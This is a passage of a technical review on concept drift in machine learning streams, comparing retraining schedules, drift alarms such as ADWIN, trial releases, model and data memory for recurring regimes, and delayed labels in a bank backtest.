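Comparisons of drift detectors usually ignore the cost of retraining and the time it takes. Dasari (August 2026) included both in a simulator and ran it 3,933 times. Each artificial stream had 10,000 cases with ten inputs per case, and a set of weights determined the label. At case 5,000, the weights switched to new values at once (abrupt drift), moved to them over 1,000 cases (gradual drift), or began to alternate between old and new values every 1,000 cases (recurring drift).

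Each run had a budget of 5, 10 or 20 retrains. Training and release together took 11, 105 or 520 cases in the main runs, and 3 or 2,050 in extra ones, during which the old model stayed in service. Dasari compared four policies:

- a schedule that spread the budget evenly over the stream
- an error threshold, which triggered a retrain when the error rate over the last 200 cases passed 27%
- ADWIN, which triggered a retrain when it detected a change in the error rate
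- no retraining

Dasari tested every policy on the same streams in two modes, with a logistic classifier that either received a small update after every case or stayed frozen between retrains. Dasari also built streams of 50,000 cases from two recorded datasets, LUFlow (network traffic, benign or malicious) and LendingClub (loans, repaid or defaulted), and planted the same three patterns in them. A difference counted as practically significant only if it exceeded both two percentage points and half a standard deviation of the paired differences.

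With per-case updates, none of the 54 comparisons between policies met that standard. Never retraining did as well as any other policy, and scheduled retraining stayed at about 77% accuracy when the release was lengthened from 3 cases to 2,050. By the time a new model was ready, the updates had adapted the old one to the new relation. On the loan data, scheduled retraining was slightly worse than no retraining (70.2% against 71.5%), because each new model learned from a small recent sample and lost some of what the old one had learned from the updates.

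With a frozen model, 44 of the 54 comparisons were practically significant. The table shows average accuracy after the drift.

| Dataset | Updates, no retraining | Frozen, schedule | Frozen, error threshold | Frozen, ADWIN | Frozen, no retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 77.4% | 65.8% | 61.1% | 58.1% | 50.5% |
| LUFlow | 96.0% | 84.4% | 75.8% | 71.2% | 28.7% |
| LendingClub | 71.5% | 70.4% | 66.7% | 69.2% | 48.9% |

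Per-case updates beat the best frozen policy by nearly 12 points on two datasets but by only one point on the loan data.

On the artificial streams, the ranking of the frozen policies depended on the type of drift.

| Drift | Schedule | Error threshold | ADWIN | No retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt | 70.3% | 61.8% | 61.4% | 48.9% |
| Gradual | 71.2% | 61.4% | 55.2% | 50.1% |
| Recurring | 56.0% | 60.1% | 57.8% | 52.5% |

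The schedule beat both alarm-based policies by 8.6 to 16 points under abrupt and gradual drift. Under recurring drift it did worse than both, because retraining on a fixed schedule coincides with the switches only by chance. The evidence for this reversal is weaker, since the 4.1-point gap between the error threshold and the schedule was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

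### Why the alarms did worse

The error-threshold policy used its entire retraining budget on noise before the drift. With a frozen model and the fastest release in the main runs, it averaged 11.7 retrains before the drift, equal to the average of the three budgets, and none after it.

The 27% threshold was too close to the model's normal error rate, which was about 23.8% before the drift. Measured over 200 cases, this rate has a standard error of 3 percentage points. The threshold was therefore only about one standard error above normal, and chance alone would push the measured rate over it about one time in seven. In one set of runs with a budget of five retrains, all five happened before the drift in two random versions of the stream and after it in a third version.

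A higher threshold might have avoided much of this waste. A 35% threshold would be almost four standard errors above the normal error rate. The abrupt drift raised a frozen model's error rate to about 51%, so a 35% threshold would still have detected it within about 100 cases. Dasari's tuning procedure included 35% as an option, but it selected the fastest-reacting setting among those with at most one false alarm.

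Slowing release to 520 cases raised the policy's accuracy after abrupt drift from 49.3% to 71.7%, slightly above the schedule's average of 70.3%. Because retrains could not overlap, the slow release happened to limit the policy to an average of 3.7 retrains before the drift, which left 4.2 for afterwards. The schedule's advantage therefore came largely from spacing out its retrains, which an alarm-based policy could also do with a minimum interval between them.

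ADWIN, by contrast, triggered retraining too rarely. With a frozen model under gradual drift, it used only 30% of its budget. Dasari limited ADWIN's window to 500 cases. Under its basic formula, the error rates of two 250-case halves must then differ by 23.5 percentage points to set off an alarm. Abrupt drift raised the frozen model's error rate by about 27 points, barely above that threshold, and ADWIN detected it in only some random versions of the stream. When the same rise is spread over 1,000 cases, the two halves never differ by more than about 7 points.

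With a window of 2,000 cases, ADWIN would have needed a difference of only 12 points between the window's halves to detect the drift, and by the end of the gradual drift they would have differed by about 14. The limit on ADWIN's window therefore explains part of its failure. Dasari also tuned both alarm-based policies only on abrupt drift, which put them at a disadvantage under gradual drift.

With the slow release, the schedule also ran only about 10 of the 20 retrains in its largest budget, because each one was still under way when the next fell due. Across all frozen-model runs with the 520-case release, the schedule used 83% of its budget, the error threshold 77% and ADWIN 23%. The schedule's accuracy fell by less than one point under abrupt and gradual drift but by 4.9 points under recurring drift, where the old model stayed in service for half of each regime. Operators can avoid skipped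 retrains by making the interval longer than training and release combined.

### The limits of Dasari's study

Dasari tested only a linear classifier, which adapts easily through small updates. Labels arrived immediately after each prediction, so the finding that retraining barely mattered might not hold where labels take weeks to arrive. Every retrain counted as one unit of budget, however much data it used. Each recorded dataset provided only three stream configurations, too few for strong statistical tests.

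The planted change also always came at the midpoint of the stream, and the retraining schedule was set using the stream's length. With a budget of five retrains, one was always due 1,000 cases after the drift began. In deployment, the next retrain could be due a day or a month after drift begins.

Dasari screened five recorded datasets and rejected three. A usable dataset needed a learnable task, a shift that could be located in time, and a loss of accuracy in at least three separately built streams. The first rejected dataset was the fraud dataset whose many shifted inputs did not consistently harm the model. Only 3.5% of its transactions were fraudulent, and its error record was so volatile that ADWIN used its whole budget on false alarms in 51 of 54 trial configurations. The second, from a wind farm, had too few well-separated years with enough positive labels. The third, from pump sensors,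 was so easy that a classifier was more than 99.97% accurate before and after the planted drift. Dasari suspects that such problems are common and have affected some published results.

### How much data a new model needs

*When to Retrain after Drift* (March 2026) studies how long to wait between an alarm and a retrain. Its CALIPER test is for data in which the current state helps predict the next one, such as readings from a machine. If nearby past states give better predictions than distant ones, the data since the alarm probably contain enough structure to learn from.

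After an alarm, CALIPER predicts each new observation with a small regression on the earlier observations since the alarm. An observation at distance r from the current state gets the weight

w = exp(−θ · r / average distance)

At θ = 0 all observations count equally, and at θ = 16 the regression relies mainly on the nearest ones. CALIPER adds up the prediction errors for seven values of θ from 0 to 16, and triggers a retrain when the total never rises from one value of θ to the next. It also requires enough observations with substantial weight:

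(Σw)² / Σw² ≥ 3(d + 1)

where d is the number of variables and the weights are those for θ = 16. With five sensors, the left side must reach 18. CALIPER needs no separate labels, because the next observation provides the answer, and no trial training of the model. The method suits sensor readings better than loan applications, where one applicant tells little about the next.

The paper tested CALIPER on motion-capture recordings, car sensors, a simulated chemical plant and simulated chaotic systems. ADWIN or KSWIN raised the drift alarms. The paper compared CALIPER with retraining on a fixed 128, 512 or 2,048 observations and with updating the model incrementally without retraining. The table gives the mean squared error of a small neural network with ADWIN alarms.

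| Data | CALIPER | 128 observations | 512 observations | 2,048 observations | Incremental updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion capture | 7.1 | 9.9 | 23.9 | 11.0 | 412.6 |
| Chemical plant | 1.79 | 2.04 | 1.80 | 2.26 | 3.70 |

The best fixed size for the chemical plant, 512 observations, was the worst for motion capture. With a Transformer, a larger type of network, the best fixed size for motion capture was 2,048. An operator therefore can't easily choose a size in advance. CALIPER was usually close to the best fixed choice, but with kernel ridge regression, a method that predicts from similar past cases, retraining on 128 observations gave a lower error than CALIPER on the chemical plant (1.85 against 2.06).

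Retraining with CALIPER beat incremental updates on all four datasets with the small network and on three of the four with the Transformer. The Transformer's exception was the car sensor dataset, where incremental updates had an error of 1.87, compared with 1.95 to 2.07 for retraining. On the chemical plant dataset, incremental updates also beat CALIPER with kernel ridge regression and with an ensemble of decision trees.

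Dasari's updated models, by contrast, did better than every frozen one. The kind of model may explain much of the difference. When the relation between inputs and labels is fixed, a logistic classifier's loss has no poor local minima, so small steps reliably move the model towards the new answer. A neural network can become unstable when its inputs and targets suddenly change. On motion capture, the small network's squared error was 58 times higher with incremental updates than with CALIPER, but its average absolute error was only six times higher, which suggests that some very large errors cause much of the gap. The networks' learning rates were also chosen on data from the start of each stream, so they may not have suited the updates after a change.

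Dasari allowed 5 to 20 retrains, each with a release delay, whereas CALIPER could trigger one after every alarm, with no release delay. The evidence favours updating a linear model when labels arrive promptly, and retraining a neural forecaster after an abrupt change once there are enough new data. Neither study tested its recommendation with labels that arrive weeks late.

### Corrupted data and trial releases

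Sadeghian and colleagues (November 2026) tested two further risks, that the new data are corrupt and that the new model is worse than the old one. They used eight recorded streams and five more made by planting changes in recorded data. Labels arrived 800 cases late, and the main tests all used a Hoeffding tree.

Their system, Retrain-Alert-Rollback (RAR), retrains only if a detector has raised an alarm, at least 70% of a 2,700-case training window has labels, and the model's accuracy has fallen by at least five percentage points. If the detector raises an alarm but either of the other conditions is not met, RAR alerts an operator and keeps the current model in service.

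A retrained model then goes through a two-stage trial. It first serves a fifth of the traffic until 300 of its predictions have labels, then all of the traffic for another 600 labelled cases, while the old model makes predictions in the background for comparison. RAR restores the old model if the new one is worse by a set margin, if it does worse than always predicting the most common class, or if the inputs look corrupt. A model that avoids these faults still needs some evidence that it is better than the old one. The process takes at least 6,390 cases from the drift to the end of the trial, including waits for labels.

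Before the main experiment, the researchers predicted that this combination would never be meaningfully worse than simpler policies and would be much better with scarce labels, a high penalty for retraining or corrupted inputs. The results contradicted this. The researchers scored each policy by its correct predictions minus a penalty for its actions. When the penalty for a retrain was as large as the loss from one prediction error, the best score on every stream went to either retraining every 2,700 cases or retraining at each ADWIN alarm. The one stream without drift ended in a tie that included RAR. Across the 13 streams, RAR's average rank among six policies was 3.65, compared with 1.77 for the schedule and 2.15 for alarms, although these differences were not statistically significant.

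Alarms did better here than in Dasari's study. On a stream with planted gradual drift, retraining at each alarm gave about 6,000 more correct predictions than retraining on the schedule, after costs. The number of retrains was not capped, so a false alarm did not use up a retrain needed later. The stream also has changes of its own, and alarms had triggered 158 retrains before the planted drift began.

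The corruption test used airline data with two kinds of fault. In the blatant version, random values replaced the inputs, and an input filter caught 99.9% of the corrupted cases. In the subtle version, some values changed units and others went missing. The filter caught 0.5% of these cases, and ADWIN raised an alarm more than 4,000 cases after the fault began. RAR's trial stage was supposed to catch any model retrained on such data.

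RAR rejected newly trained models after the subtle fault in 22 of 30 runs, but it still scored about 25,800 correct predictions lower than retraining at each alarm. It beat only the policies that never retrained.

This result is weak evidence about corruption, because RAR was also about 28,700 behind on the same airline data without a planted fault. Much of the deficit probably came from its handling of flight data in general. Its condition on labels left it with 1,890 to 2,289 training cases in the blatant version, compared with 2,700 for the simpler policies, and Hoeffding trees split badly on a flight-number input with 6,585 values. The planted fault also lasted until the end of the stream, so a model fitted to corrupted inputs would have kept receiving them. Retraining on corrupted data would do more harm if engineers soon repaired the fault.

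After a system restores an old model because of corrupt inputs, it has to block retraining for a while, or it may learn from the fault again. Sadeghian and colleagues tested recovery from a temporary fault with two kinds of block: a fixed one lasting 5,000 cases and a flexible one that ends once the inputs have been clean for 200 cases. In their original test, neither block was active when the real drift arrived, so they built a second stream in which the fixed block was still active at that point. The flexible block ended 146 cases before the drift, and overall accuracy was 67.0% with the flexible block and 62.5% with the fixed one. They call this proof that the mechanism can help, but the size of the benefit depends on a stream designed to produce it.

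### When trial releases cost more than they save

Trial releases lowered the score in most tests when retraining required few resources. Adding the two-stage trial to alarm-based retraining lowered the score on 11 of 13 streams and raised it on one. Removing the trial from RAR, which also removed its ability to restore an old model, raised the score on 11. On two streams built from forest-cover data, the trial rejected about 57 new models per run, many of which would have done better than the old model. The few hundred labelled cases in a trial may not represent the thousands that follow, and the old model stays in service while the trial runs.

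On the stream with planted abrupt drift, alarm-based retraining refitted the model 25 times per run, while RAR refitted it about four times but made about 1,250 more prediction errors. RAR therefore did better overall than alarm-based retraining only if each retrain was counted as equivalent to more than roughly 64 errors. It also beat scheduled retraining and never retraining if each retrain counted as between 237 and 961 errors. Above 961, never retraining did better than RAR.

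Four streams had a range of retraining costs in which RAR beat all three alternatives, with lower limits between 41 and 237 errors per retrain. Four others had no such range, and results on the remaining five varied too much between runs to establish one. The researchers had planned to test costs of 0.1 to 5 errors per retrain, where frequent retraining carries almost no penalty, and found where RAR could win only when they later calculated the break-even points.

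The time between drifts also mattered. Counting each retrain as one error, RAR beat alarm-based retraining on two of the three streams whose changes were far enough apart for it to complete its process. It did worse on three of the four streams with faster or continuous change and was indistinguishable from alarm-based retraining on the fourth. Seven streams are too few to confirm the pattern, but it is consistent with the length of RAR's process, which takes 6,390 cases and so can't finish before the next change when changes come every 2,000.

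### When a retrain pays for itself

A detector can't take the price of retraining into account. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, divide time into periods and write the cost of a retraining plan as

cost = α × (number of retrains) + Σ (error rate of the model in use in each period)

where α is the cost of one retrain divided by the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong. If a retrain costs as much as 3,500 mistakes and the model makes 7,000 predictions per week, α is 0.5.

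They also prove an upper limit on how many retrains the best plan can contain:

retrains ≤ T − √(α/L)

T is the number of periods, and L is the most that training on the next period's data can change the error rate. With T = 8, L = 0.01 and α = 0.5, the limit is 0.93, so no retrain is worthwhile. The formula leaves a wide margin, because in this example retraining is not worthwhile at any α above 0.20. A model retrained in the fourth period can have an error rate at most 0.04 lower than the original's and serves for five periods, so it saves at most 0.20, and no other timing saves more.

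The operator can't know future error rates, so Regol and colleagues forecast them. A simple regression on the records of earlier models predicts how accurate each existing or future model will be in each later period. Their method retrains if retraining lowers the 95th percentile of the forecast total cost. Cash App's *When to Retrain a Machine Learning Model*, a summary by members of the same team, explains that an operator needs only a rough value for α and some records of past performance.

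On recorded electricity prices, the method's behaviour changed with the cost of retraining, but ADWIN's did not. The table also includes the best possible plan, calculated with full knowledge of future error rates.

| Policy | Retrains at α = 0.1 | Total cost at α = 0.1 | Retrains at α = 0.9 | Total cost at α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 1.0 | 2.47 | 1.0 | 3.27 |
| Forecasting method | 2.5 | 2.24 | 0.1 | 2.69 |
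| Best possible plan | 5.6 | 1.93 | 0 | 2.68 |

ADWIN triggered too few retrains when the retraining cost was low and too many when it was high. The forecasting method closed about two thirds of the gap between ADWIN and the best plan on an artificial dataset with planted concept drift, averaged over a range of retraining costs. It had the lowest cost of any practical method on six of the seven datasets.

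The formula's success depends on future losses of accuracy resembling past ones. Records of slow decay are little help in predicting an abrupt change. The formula also assumes that a new model enters service in the same period the operator decides to retrain.

### What planted drift cannot show

The experimenter chooses the size and shape of a planted change, and both affect which policy performs best. Dasari's abrupt drift left a frozen model about as accurate as a coin toss, and Sadeghian and colleagues flipped the labels in theirs. Damage of this kind shows up quickly in the error record. An operator whose model has lost two percentage points of accuracy will take much longer to detect the drift and gain less from retraining.

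As *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* points out, artificial streams also often have simplified distributions and unrealistic patterns of drift, so it is unclear whether the results carry over to real streams. Planting changes in recorded data makes the inputs more realistic but makes false alarms harder to count, because the recorded data may already contain drift. Sadeghian and colleagues therefore treat their count of retrains before the planted change as an upper limit on the number of false ones.

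Settings that work well on one stream can work badly on another. When Sadeghian and colleagues changed RAR's settings one at a time, 10 of 21 changes helped on one group of streams and hurt on another. Sending a tenth of the traffic to a new model instead of a fifth gained 12,384 points on the corrupted airline stream but lost 2,945 on the stream with a temporary fault followed by drift. With a Hoeffding tree as the learner, RAR beat alarm-based retraining on the latter stream, but with naive Bayes it lost.

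Planted drift also can't show how often harmful changes occur in deployment or how long each new regime lasts, which determine whether retraining is worthwhile. The two recorded datasets that passed Dasari's screening have the same limitation, because Dasari chose the time and pattern of their drift too.

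## Experiments in which old conditions return

When an earlier regime returns, an operator can, instead of retraining, bring back a model or training data saved from the last time it occurred. None of the policies in Dasari's recurring-drift tests saved either one. In experiments that did, the accuracy gains ranged from almost nothing to several percentage points, depending largely on how long a model takes to relearn the regime.

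### Three ways to meet a returning regime

Wu and colleagues tested TabPFN, the frozen tabular model that adapts only through the labelled rows in its context. Their first test used streams from three standard generators. Each stream cycled three times through three or four regimes, staying in each for 2,000 rows at a time. The model predicted rows in batches of 100 and received the labels for each batch before predicting the next. The table shows its accuracy over the first five batches after an old regime returned.

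| Contents of the context | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The latest 1,000 rows | 17% to 51% |
| Only rows since the last DDM alarm | 81% to 88% |
| Stored rows from the regime's earlier visits | at least 99% |

With the latest 1,000 rows as context, the model kept predicting according to the regime that had just ended. Even at the fifth batch, only 400 of those rows came from the returned regime and 600 came from the previous one, and this kind of model tends to follow the majority of rows in its context.

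No deployed system could reach the 99% accuracy, because Wu and colleagues supplied the right rows at the moment the old regime returned. A real system needs at least one labelled batch to find out which regime is back. If that first batch scores 17% to 51% and the other four score 99%, the average is 83% to 89%, about what the model achieved by emptying its context at each alarm. These regimes take only about 200 rows to relearn, so starting afresh loses little accuracy beyond the unavoidable loss on the first batch. On 30 complete streams from six generators, MICE, Wu and colleagues' library of stored rows, was only 0.1 percentage points more accurate than emptying the context.

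### What a stored regime is worth

Wu and colleagues derived a formula for the benefit of memory. Let a(n) be the model's accuracy when its context holds n rows of a regime. This is the relearning curve. If the library holds s rows of that regime and a visit lasts J batches of B rows, the average gain over a learner that empties its context at the moment of the change is

gain = (1/J) · Σ max(0, a(s) − a(jB)) + first-batch term

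where the sum runs from j = 1 to J − 1, and jB stops growing at the context limit of 1,000 rows. The sum is the area between the relearning curve and a horizontal line at the accuracy of the stored rows. The first-batch term is at most 1/J in size, because both learners predict that batch before any labels from the new visit arrive.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regime returns for 500 rows and that the stored rows give 90% accuracy.

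| Batch since the return | Labelled rows so far | Accuracy when relearning | Accuracy with stored rows | Gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 50% | 90% | 40 |
| 3 | 200 | 60% | 90% | 30 |
| 4 | 300 | 68% | 90% | 22 |
| 5 | 400 | 74% | 90% | 16 |

The gaps add up to 108 points, an average gain of 21.6 points over the five batches. If the visit lasts 2,000 rows and the relearning curve climbs steadily to 90% at 1,000 rows, the gaps add up to about 140 points, but the average gain over 20 batches is only 7 points. A regime that the model learns from a single batch offers no gain, however long it stays. The gain also shrinks if the library holds less data from the regime. If it holds only 500 rows and they give 78% accuracy, the gain over the 500-row visit falls to 12 points.

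Wu and colleagues checked the formula on artificial streams whose inputs form 5, 30 or 100 clusters. Each of three regimes assigns its own classes to the clusters, and the inputs keep the same distribution throughout, so only labels can show which regime is active. Relearning took 50 rows with 5 clusters and more than 1,000 with 100. When the learner was given the times of the changes, the measured gains were within 0.7 points of the formula's predictions for every combination of cluster count and visit length.

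Relearning curves measured beforehand were also used to predict the gains of complete versions of MICE. Across the six combinations, the rank correlation between predicted and observed gains was 0.94, and it was 0.83 on fresh streams. In the hardest combination, the formula predicted a gain of 10.4 points, and the observed gain was 8.6. An operator can measure such a curve before building a library by training on growing samples from one past regime and noting where accuracy levels off.

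### Mixed memories

The formula assumes that each stored set comes from one regime. A simple version of MICE closes a set every 500 rows, which works if the regimes also change at multiples of 500 rows. In that case, it did about 3 points better than emptying the context. When the changes came 200 rows into the sets, it did nearly 4 points worse. Restarting the sets at the true changes brought the gain back, so mixing regimes within a set had caused the loss.

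Each mixed set held 300 rows from one regime and 200 from another. In the idealised theory, a set with a 60% majority works as well as a pure one. One likely reason the results differed from this theory is that the sets were small. With 500 rows spread over 100 clusters, each cluster has about five rows, and by chance the regime with 200 rows has the majority in about a third of the clusters.

A late alarm contaminates memory in the same way, because rows that arrive between the change and the alarm are added to the old regime's set. To avoid this, the full version of MICE compares recent error rates with earlier ones and dates the change to the batch where the difference is clearest. It placed 570 of 576 changes in the correct batch or the next one. On 72 streams with changes at random positions, it was more accurate than emptying the context on 70, by an average of 2.9 points. The gain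 was 5.2 points when visits lasted 500 rows and 1.5 points when they lasted 2,000, which is consistent with the formula.

These changes were abrupt and altered many of the labels, so they were easy to date. Detecting a rise in the error rate from 10% to 12% takes about 1,050 labelled cases even with a well-tuned CUSUM, far more than the 200 rows that were enough to spoil the stored sets here. Mixing data from such similar regimes also does less damage, but Wu and colleagues did not test whether this makes up for the slower detection.

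### The same memory on recorded streams

Memory helped less on recorded data. The table gives average accuracy on the artificial cluster streams, the generator streams and 29 recorded streams, which include electricity prices, flight delays and insect sensors.

| Method | Cluster streams | Generator streams | Recorded streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest 1,000 rows | 61.9% | 87.6% | 83.3% |
| Context emptied at each alarm | 84.1% | 94.8% | 81.5% |
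| Mix of three recent windows | 81.6% | 94.6% | 83.0% |
| MICE | 86.4% | 95.0% | 83.8% |
| Adaptive random forest | 67.7% | 88.0% | 73.4% |

Emptying the context worked well on artificial data but was the least accurate of the four TabPFN methods on recorded data, where it was up to 9.6 points less accurate than a plain window on individual streams. MICE was more accurate than the plain window on 24 of the 29 recorded streams and never more than 0.23 points less accurate. The slower rule that blends MICE's answer with the plain window's helps limit these losses. A version of MICE without that rule was up to 2.3 points less accurate than the plain window.

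Wu and colleagues removed only the stored rows from MICE to measure their value. Accuracy fell by 5.6 points on the cluster streams but by only 0.35 points on the recorded ones. On the cluster streams, one stored set was clearly best and received almost all the weight. On the recorded streams, the best candidate's loss was typically only 0.01 lower than the next one's, so MICE's weighting rule gives it just 1.1 times the weight. Old regimes may seldom return in the recorded streams, or they may be easy to relearn. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because nobody has labelled the regimes.

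MICE's largest gain over the plain window, 4.7 points, came on a stream of webcam images in which the model identifies buildings beside the Rialto bridge in Venice. The light follows a daily cycle while the buildings stay the same, so the recurring change is largely in the inputs. Memory can therefore also help with recurring input drift.

Lengthening the window is a simpler alternative. A plain window of 3,000 rows was more accurate than the fixed-set version of MICE on 21 of the 29 recorded streams and ran about 2.5 times as fast. MICE still had a higher average accuracy, by 0.31 points, because it led by 3.3 to 5.5 points on four insect streams and by 6.9 on the Rialto stream. A longer window is therefore the better first choice unless an operator has evidence that difficult regimes recur.

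Wu and colleagues also tested nine stretches of ransomware and network-intrusion data that they had not used while developing the method. They had predicted that MICE would be the most accurate of the TabPFN methods on at least six, but it was the most accurate on only four. All the methods averaged about 98.5% accuracy, which left little room for memory to improve it.

Other ways of choosing which rows to keep have also shown little benefit on their own. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) proposed CURE, which favours uncertain cases and drops redundant ones, in *Bounded Context Management for Tabular Foundation Models on Stream Learning*, and reported a relative improvement of up to 27% over classical stream learners. When Verma and colleagues tested CURE on nine streams, it averaged 85.7% accuracy, compared with 86.0% for the same network with a plain window. Much of the improvement over classical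 learners therefore probably comes from the network.

One of those nine streams had recurring drift, with three regimes that each returned for 5,000 rows at a time. Memory can help little when regimes last that long. Apart from the first batch, the formula limits the gain to a fifth of the difference in accuracy between a context of 1,000 rows and one of 100. The choice of network mattered more. With the same kind of window, accuracy on this stream was 64.6% for an early version of TabPFN and 78.9% for TabFM, a much larger network. None of the policies that Verma and colleagues tested grouped rows by regime, so their study does not measure what a library like MICE would have added.

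### Reusing trained models

Most systems that store past models for reuse search them only after a drift alarm. Halstead, Koh and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Probabilistic Framework for Adapting to Changing and Recurring Concepts* that this fails when a stored model becomes the better choice without a clear drop in the current model's accuracy. Their system, SELeCT, checks all its stored models against recent data after every case and records which conditions have tended to follow which. To avoid switching back and forth because of noise, it changes models only when another one has been significantly more suitable over a recent window.

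The researchers tested SELeCT with Hoeffding trees on seven streams, four of them built from recorded data. The recorded datasets had known conditions, such as the temperature at which a sensor recorded insects, and they arranged the data so that every condition occurred three times. The table reports kappa, a measure of accuracy corrected for chance, on which guessing scores about 0 and perfect prediction scores 1. The last column gives the kappa of a system that always picks the right model 100 cases after a change.

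| Stream | One tree, never replaced | Search only after alarms (FiCSUM) | SELeCT | Right model every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly generated trees | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Insects at six temperatures | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Simulated air quality | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Survey answers, two age groups | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.27 |

On the survey data, even perfect selection gains only 0.03 over a tree that ignores the changes. On the randomly generated trees, it gains 0.31, and SELeCT achieves most of that. When the researchers made the generated trees deeper, and so slower to learn, every system became less accurate, but good selection helped more. Wu and colleagues found the same with a different kind of learner.

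SELeCT's continuous checking helped most with gradual drift. When each change on an insect stream took 2,500 cases instead of happening at once, kappa fell from 0.94 to 0.87 for SELeCT and from 0.93 to 0.76 for FiCSUM. SELeCT needs more computation because it evaluates every stored model on every case, whereas FiCSUM does so only after an alarm. In all these tests, labels were available immediately. If labels arrived late, a system that relies on them would also be late to recognise a returning regime.

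FiCSUM is itself an attempt to recognize returning regimes. Halstead, Koh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Fingerprinting Concepts in Data Streams with Supervised and Unsupervised Meta-Information*, posted online after the comparison with SELeCT, that two very different stored models can have the same error rate on recent cases. FiCSUM therefore describes each regime by at least 65 statistics of its inputs, labels and errors, and learns which of them distinguish the regimes in a given stream.

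Older work found a similar split between artificial and recorded data. *Recurring Concept Meta-learning for Evolving Data Streams* (Anderson, Koh and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that responds to an alarm by training two models side by side, a new one and a copy of the most suitable stored one, and uses whichever is more accurate. Training a copy protects the stored original if the match turns out to be wrong. On artificial streams with recurring regimes, the system was significantly more accurate than an adaptive random forest. On recorded data, it was six times faster and not significantly less accurate.

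A library can also combine its models. Zhao, Cai and Zhou (2018), in *Handling Concept Drift via Model Reuse*, reduce each stored model's weight exponentially as its loss grows. With k stored models and a suitably chosen step size, they show that the total loss over a stretch of data exceeds the best stored model's loss L by at most

√(2L · ln k) + ln k

where the loss on each case is between 0 and 1. With ten stored models, the best of which loses 20 over a stretch, the extra loss is at most 12. But the guarantee only compares the library with its own contents. If the best stored model loses 300 because none of them fits the current regime, the library can lose up to 340.

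### Neural networks just after a switch

A neural network that keeps learning with a single set of weights has no separate copy of what it learned earlier, and it may be least accurate on an old regime just after it starts learning a new one. De Lange and colleagues identified this temporary, sharp drop in 2022 and called it the stability gap. It matters for recurring drift because an interruption may be brief. If a machine runs in a fault mode for an hour and then returns to normal, the network's accuracy on normal conditions could still be near its lowest.

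De Lange and colleagues measured how the gap depends on the difference between tasks by training a network on three sets of handwritten digits, each rotated by a fixed angle from the one before. The network rehearsed with 1,000 stored images throughout. Increasing the rotation from 10 to 80 degrees lowered final accuracy by only 6.6 points, but the lowest accuracy on earlier tasks fell from 94.3% to 69.2%. One method designed to block updates that would raise the loss on stored examples had a larger gap than ordinary rehearsal.

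The gap has since appeared in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026), in *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, trained four algorithms to balance a pole in three versions of the task that differed only in how they encoded the sensor readings. Although the algorithms kept practising all earlier versions in equal shares after each switch, all four got sharply worse at earlier versions after at least one switch, then recovered partially or completely.

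For two of the algorithms, Pusch and colleagues then blended the weights from before and after the switch in varying proportions. All the blends performed well on the first version of the task, so the drop was avoidable and came from the path that training took between two good sets of weights.

*Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (July 2026) raises the weight of new examples gradually from zero after a switch, which substantially reduced the drop in performance. The optimiser in *STABLE* (2026) pulls the model's weights back more strongly after a switch, which improved retention of earlier tasks. The method in *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (2025) also reduced the drop, but it did not improve final performance.

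These remedies suit a network whose old answers are still right. Under concept drift, the same input needs a new answer, so if the new examples were phased in slowly, the network would keep giving the wrong answer for longer.

### Repetition and useful forgetting

Repetition can make a network forget less. In *Class-Incremental Learning with Repetition* (2023), each image class had a 20% chance of reappearing at every stage of training. A network trained without any protection against forgetting at first lost all its accuracy on absent classes, but that accuracy rose as training went on. *Reawakening knowledge* (2024) trained large networks on a repeating cycle of documents, and the networks began to recover their performance on a document before seeing it again. In both cases, the old and new material did not conflict. When two regimes require opposite answers to the same input, one set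 of weights cannot learn to give both, however often the regimes alternate, unless something in the input shows which regime applies.

Forgetting can also accompany faster learning. Sanati and colleagues measured how much a network forgets by training a copy of it on its own predictions for up to 40 updates. These predictions contain no new information, so any systematic change in the copy's predictions is a loss of something the network had learned. In a regression task, they varied the network's size and its training momentum, which is how strongly each update continues in the direction of earlier ones. Networks that forgot a moderate amount learned fastest. Those that forgot very little adapted slowly, and those that forgot a lot learned unstably.

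This result does not show that discarding an old regime is useful. The regression data came from one unchanging distribution, and Sanati and colleagues measured how quickly the training loss fell, not how well the network handled a returning condition. Size and momentum also affect learning speed in other ways, so forgetting may not have caused the difference. In a separate test, forgetting rose abruptly when the classes changed. An operator can accept this forgetting in the weights and still store old rows or a copy of the old model, but must then recognise when to use them.

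## Backtests on recorded data

A backtest runs a retraining policy over recorded data in time order, as if an operator had used it when the data first arrived. The drift is real, so its size, shape and timing don't depend on an experimenter's choices. If the records include the date each true label arrived, the label delay is real too.

But recorded data rarely show when the relation changed. For example, nobody can tell whether old regimes returned in the 29 recorded streams on which MICE's stored rows added little. Some recordings contain no usable drift, and Dasari rejected three of the five datasets screened. A backtest can therefore compare the total scores of whole policies, but it gives little evidence about whether any single alarm was right.

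A backtest also leaves out the effect of the model's decisions on the data. If a better fraud filter had blocked a gang's transfers in March, the gang might have changed its methods in April, but the April records are the same whichever filter the researchers test. Each recording also provides only one history. With planted drift, researchers can average over hundreds of random versions of a stream, but in a backtest a small difference between two policies may be due to chance.

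### A bank with a 38-day delay

The most detailed backtest of delays is in *On the Impact of Industrial Delays when Mitigating Distribution Drifts*, by Simonetto, Cordy and colleagues. They worked with BGL BNP Paribas, a Luxembourg bank that uses a model to classify transactions as accepted or refused based on the client's recent activity. The correct label typically arrives after 10 days, and a new model then spends 28 days in quality checks before it goes into service. The bank's security rules forbid updating the model after each transaction, because staff must check live data before a model learns from them.

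The dataset contains 1,093,587 transactions over 5.6 years. The researchers could not use the bank's own model, so they built a similar random forest of 100 decision trees and trained it on the first 400,000 transactions. They scored it by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which suits data in which one class is much more common. An MCC of 0 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect prediction.

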